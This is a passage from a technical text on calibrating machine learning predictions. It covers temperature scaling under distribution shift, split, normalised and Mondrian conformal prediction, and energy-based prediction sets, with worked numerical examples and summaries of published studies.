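Both methods need the label to measure difficulty, so they cannot compute it for a new input. They rely on the network learning to be less confident on inputs that resemble the hard training examples. The newer methods below estimate difficulty at prediction time and work with an already trained network.

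### Calibration data of the wrong difficulty

A correction learned on one set of images can be wrong for a harder or easier set. Suppose a two-class network has a score gap of 3 on every image and is right on 90% of the calibration set. The best temperature is 1.37, which gives every image a confidence of 0.90. If the network is right on only 70% of the new images, that confidence is too high, and lowering it to 0.70 would require a temperature of 3.54. If the calibration set is harder than the new images, the network will be underconfident instead.

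In *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*, Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023) tested how the difficulty of the calibration set affects calibration on ImageNet. They measured a dataset's difficulty by the number of wrong answers per right one, and varied it by changing the mix of images that the network had got right and wrong. Calibration was best when the set was about as difficult as the test data, at 0.27 wrong answers per right one, and got worse when the set was easier or harder. But a set made harder by adding images that the network got wrong will contain more confident mistakes than naturally hard data.

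Their remedy is a weighted average of two corrections, one from the original calibration set and one from a very hard version of it with ten wrong answers for every right one. The weight on the first is the average confidence on the new images divided by the average confidence on the calibration set, so it can be computed without new labels. For example, suppose the first correction multiplies the class scores by 0.8 and the second by 0.1. If average confidence is 0.60 on the new images and 0.80 on the calibration set, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the combined multiplier is 0.625. The temperature, which is the inverse of the multiplier, rises from 1.25 to 1.6.

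The table gives the calibration error of a ResNet-152 in percentage points:

| Test images | No correction | Temperature scaling | With the combined correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs like ImageNet's | 9.5 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| Sketches | 24.6 | 15.8 | 10.4 |
| Artistic renditions | 17.9 | 10.5 | 6.7 |
| Photographs chosen to fool networks | 50.9 | 42.6 | 38.1 |

The improvement is substantial for sketches and renditions but small for photographs chosen to fool networks. The weight depends on the network's average confidence, which stays too high when the network is confidently wrong. The method also applies one correction to a whole dataset, so it cannot help with a mixture of easy and hard images.

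### Split conformal prediction

For regression, the counterpart of a confidence level is an interval around the prediction. Conformal prediction gives such intervals a guaranteed average rate of containing the truth. The split version has four steps:

1. Train a model on one part of the data.
2. Compute the absolute residuals on a separate calibration set of n examples and sort them by size.
3. For a target rate of 1 − α, take the residual in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
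4. For a new input, report the interval from the prediction minus q to the prediction plus q.

With 99 calibration examples and a target of 90%, q is the 90th smallest residual. If the new example comes from the same source as the calibration examples, its residual is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places it is no larger than q, so the interval contains the true value. The formal condition is exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the examples does not depend on their order.

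The guarantee does not depend on the quality of the model or the shape of the noise. A poor model has large residuals, so its intervals are wide. But the guarantee holds only on average over all inputs. Because every interval has the same width, the intervals are too wide for easy inputs and too narrow for hard ones.

### Dividing by difficulty

Normalised conformal prediction changes the score. It divides each calibration residual by an estimate of the input's difficulty, takes the quantile of these ratios, and multiplies by the difficulty of the new input:

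interval = prediction ± q × difficulty

Dividing a residual of 0.4 by a difficulty of 0.5 gives 0.8, and dividing a residual of 3 by a difficulty of 2 gives 1.5. If the quantile of all such ratios is 1.6, multiplying it by the difficulty gives intervals of ±0.8 for inputs with a difficulty of 0.5 and ±3.2 for inputs with a difficulty of 2.

Suppose the residuals are Gaussian, with a standard deviation equal to the difficulty, and half the inputs are of each kind. The two methods then compare as follows, with rounded figures:

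| Difficulty | Constant interval | Coverage | Scaled interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ±2.6 | 100% | ±0.8 | 90% |
| 2 | ±2.6 | 80% | ±3.2 | 90% |

Both methods produce intervals that contain the true value 90% of the time on average, but the scaled intervals are narrower, averaging ±2.0. Only the relative sizes of the difficulties matter, because multiplying them all by ten would make q ten times smaller and leave the intervals unchanged. A network whose predicted variances have all shrunk by the same factor can therefore still provide good difficulty estimates.

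George, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification via conformal prediction in data assimilation*, scaled prediction intervals by difficulty in a simplified one-dimensional model of the atmosphere. They used a neural network to adjust the output of a fast method for estimating the state of the weather to match that of a slower, more accurate method. To estimate difficulty, they trained a random forest to predict the size of the network's residuals. The scaled and constant intervals both had about 90% coverage, but the scaled ones were roughly 40% narrower for wind speed and half as wide for fluid height. Some sharp peaks still fell outside the scaled intervals.

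The intervals for rainfall were not scaled by difficulty. Rainfall is zero at many points, and the difficulty there can be close to zero, which makes the ratio of residual to difficulty unstable. For example, a residual of 0.01 and a difficulty of 0.0001 give a ratio of 100, and enough ratios like this would widen every interval. Adding a small constant to every difficulty would limit the problem.

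George and colleagues also tested conformalised quantile regression, which starts from a network's predicted 5th and 95th percentiles and moves both outwards or both inwards by the same amount. Its intervals were wider than the scaled ones for wind and height. For rainfall, they were somewhat narrower than the constant ones and asymmetric, which suits a quantity that cannot go below zero.

Any model that predicts a spread can supply the difficulty estimate. In *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction*, Schweizer, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) combine conformal prediction with quantile regression, ensembles and networks that randomly switch off units. They note that the variance from the ensembles and from these networks reflects mainly epistemic uncertainty. Scaling the intervals by that variance may therefore not widen them where only the noise in the data increases. Their data are time series,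 in which later examples often differ from earlier ones, so they keep replacing old calibration examples with recent ones and aim only for approximate coverage.

### Difficulty bins

Another approach, Mondrian conformal prediction, sorts the calibration examples into bins and computes a separate q for each. The coverage guarantee then holds on average within each bin. *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression* (Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman, 2023) compares binning with scaling and relates their coverage for particular kinds of input to assumptions about the data. Scaling gives equal coverage at every input if the ratio of residual to difficulty has the same distribution everywhere. Binning by difficulty mainly requires the difficulty estimates to rank examples correctly.

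Suppose the true standard deviations of the residuals are 1 and 4, but the estimated difficulties are 1 and 2. The order is right but the proportion is wrong. For equal numbers of each kind of input and Gaussian residuals, the results are:

| True standard deviation | Estimated difficulty | Scaled interval | Coverage | Binned interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | ±2.6 | 99% | ±1.6 | 90% |
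| 4 | 2 | ±5.2 | 81% | ±6.6 | 90% |

Binning corrects the mistake, but every input in a bin gets the same interval width, even if some are harder than others. The width also jumps at the boundary between bins, and each bin needs enough calibration examples.

Lavi and colleagues sorted examples into ten bins by the difficulty score they built for boosted trees. The table gives average results on their regression datasets for models with 100 trees and a target of 90%. The gaps are differences from the target, in percentage points, across ten groups of test examples.

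| Method | Coverage (%) | Width | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant width | 90.2 | 45.2 | 3.5 | 20.5 |
| Quantile regression | 90.4 | 68.1 | 1.9 | 8.7 |
| Standard Mondrian bins | 90.5 | 44.0 | 1.7 | 12.7 |
| Difficulty bins | 90.4 | 43.6 | 0.5 | 2.7 |

Coverage cannot exceed a 90% target by more than 10 points, so a gap of 20.5 points means constant-width intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time in the worst group. The difficulty bins removed most of that gap without widening the intervals on average, although the average width combines datasets with different units and is a poor guide to the width on any one of them. On the classification datasets, standard Mondrian bins did nearly as well as difficulty bins, with a largest gap of 4.2 points compared with 3.6.

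The comparison favours the difficulty bins because the researchers used the same score to form the ten test groups. A fairer test would measure coverage in groups that neither method had used. If the score included the sequence of errors, which requires labels, each test example's bin also depended on its true answer.

### Prediction sets for classifiers

For a classifier, conformal prediction outputs a set of labels instead of an interval. The simplest version gives each label a score of 1 minus its predicted probability and computes q from the scores of the true labels in the calibration set. If q is 0.8, the set for a new image contains every label with a predicted probability of at least 0.2. Adaptive prediction sets (APS) instead score each label based on the total probability of the classes ranked at or above it. Ideally, the sets are small for easy images and large for hard ones.

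Akhavan Attar and colleagues argue that softmax removes useful information about difficulty. Class scores of 10 and 4 give the same probabilities as scores of 6 and 0, because softmax depends only on the differences. They therefore add a measure of the overall level of the scores, called negative free energy:

energy = log Σ exp(z_k)

The energy is 10.0 for the first pair of scores and 6.0 for the second. For the two CIFAR-100 images with confidences of 1.0 and 0.998, it was 32.5 and 14.1. The method multiplies every label's score by a smooth function of the energy, which nearly equals the energy when the energy is large. This is equivalent to dividing each image's threshold by the value of that function, so the harder of the two images gets a threshold 2.3 times as high and can have a larger prediction set.

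The table gives the average number of classes in the sets that APS produced with a ResNet-50:

| Target coverage | ImageNet | ImageNet with energy | Places365 | Places365 with energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.60 | 1.66 | 7.56 | 7.11 |
| 95% | 3.99 | 3.84 | 14.28 | 12.98 |
| 97.5% | 11.72 | 10.11 | 24.92 | 22.32 |
| 99% | 39.08 | 32.93 | 46.81 | 40.73 |

The gain on ImageNet is large at 99% but absent at 90%, where most sets already contain only one or two classes, which leaves little to remove.

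The researchers also gave a network trained on CIFAR-100 photographs of places, which it had not been trained to classify. At a target of 90%, the energy term increased the average APS set from 6 to 87 of the 100 classes, a clear sign that the network's predictions were unreliable. With two other standard scores, however, the average set grew only from about 4 classes to between 5 and 6. The usual training loss does not change if every class score for an image rises by the same amount, so it does not directly require familiar images to have high energy. The link between familiarity and high energy is an observed pattern, and a new kind of network could behave differently.

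Jang and Lee instead sort images into bins by how sensitive the prediction is to noise and set a separate threshold for each bin. They tested nine ImageNet classifiers, sorting 20,000 test images into 50 equal groups and recording the largest gap between any group's coverage and the target. At a target of 90%, this gap averaged 30.4 percentage points across the classifiers for the simplest method, 6.5 for APS and 5.0 for the simplest method with difficulty bins. On average, the simplest method produced the smallest sets and APS the largest, while the binned sets were similar in size to those of the other methods.

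A gap of 5.0 points is close to the smallest this test could show, because with 400 images in each group, chance alone would usually produce a largest gap of nearly 4 points. But as in the boosted-tree study, the test grouped images by the same kind of difficulty estimate that the method used.

### Limits of the coverage guarantee

Scaling intervals by estimated difficulty preserves the guarantee of average coverage even if the estimates are useless. Suppose every input has Gaussian residuals with a standard deviation of 1, but difficulties of 0.5 and 2 are assigned at random. The intervals are then ±1.3 and ±5.1, with coverage of 80% and 100%. Average coverage is still 90%, but the intervals are on average almost twice as wide as the constant ±1.6 that would have been enough. A check of average coverage would not reveal the uneven coverage or the extra width.

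Exact coverage at every possible input is impossible without assumptions about the data. If the inputs are continuous, a dataset almost never contains the same input twice, so the targets at a new input could behave differently from those at all its neighbours. A method that allowed for every such possibility would need infinitely wide intervals. In practice, researchers assume that similar inputs have similar errors, or settle for coverage within a limited number of groups.

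Within a bin, the guarantee again holds only on average. If 95% of the examples in an easy bin have 92% coverage and the other 5%, a rare group, have 52%, the bin's coverage is exactly 90%. More bins can help only if the rare group gets its own bin and that bin has enough calibration examples.

Coverage is less reliable in small bins. With a target of 90%, the actual coverage for new examples typically differs from the target by about 1 percentage point when a bin has 1,000 calibration examples, about 3 points when it has 100, and about 6 when it has 20. Rounding also raises the average coverage of small bins above the target. With 18 examples, the rule selects the largest residual, so average coverage is 94.7%. With fewer than nine, the rule cannot give a finite interval. Jang and Lee saw this kind of excess coverage when they applied their method to a small medical dataset.

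Using the same calibration examples to draw the bin boundaries and set the thresholds guarantees coverage only on average. Guaranteeing it in each bin requires separate examples for each step, which leaves even fewer per bin.

All of these guarantees fail if the new data differ from the calibration data, just as temperature scaling does on a harder test set. If every new input were of the hard kind in the first Gaussian example, the constant intervals of ±2.6 would contain the truth only 80% of the time. The scaled intervals would still contain it 90% of the time, because they are already wide enough for hard inputs. Good scaling or binning therefore protects against a change in the mix of easy and hard inputs, but not against a change in the size of the errors at a given difficulty.

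### Learned variance or a separate difficulty score

A learned variance is a natural choice for scaling regression intervals. Its square root is in the same units as the residuals, and the variance includes both noise and the model's own errors, which the width of an interval should reflect. Its main weaknesses come from training, which can give hard examples too little weight or shrink some variances more than others. Fitting the mean first and then fitting the variance head to held-out residuals avoids most of these problems.

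A separate difficulty score is more useful when the model doesn't output variances or when the relative sizes of its variances are wrong. The score can draw on a different source of information, such as how the model's predictions change when its inputs are altered. If examples are grouped into bins by score, the score only needs to rank them well. For a classifier, however, a score computed from the same inputs can improve on the loss estimate implied by the classifier's own probabilities only where those probabilities are miscalibrated.

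The few direct comparisons have mixed results. Lavi and colleagues used difficulty to decide which regression predictions to withhold, and measured the error on the rest relative to the error with no abstention, averaged over all abstention rates. With 100 trees, the variance between models in an ensemble did better than their difficulty score (0.32 against 0.49, where lower is better), but with 1,000 trees their score did better (0.29 against 0.35). The ensemble's variance measures disagreement between models, so these results don't establish how well a variance head would do.

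Jang and Lee made a closer comparison with a network that uses photographs of the retina to predict how well a patient can see. The network outputs a mean and a standard deviation. They compared intervals scaled by that standard deviation with a version that also sorts the images into difficulty bins and sets a separate threshold for each bin. With the bins, the average interval width followed the average error more closely for every network and target rate they tried. The binned version's gaps in coverage were similar to those of most other methods, partly because the bins were small and gave too much coverage.

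A developer can therefore combine the two, using the learned variance to set the width for each input and the bins to correct it where it is consistently too small or too large. With only a few hundred calibration examples, scaling alone is probably safer, since ten bins would leave a few dozen examples in each. With several thousand, a developer can use the bins and also set some examples aside to check coverage in groups that were not used to choose the widths, such as patients of different ages or photographs from different cameras.
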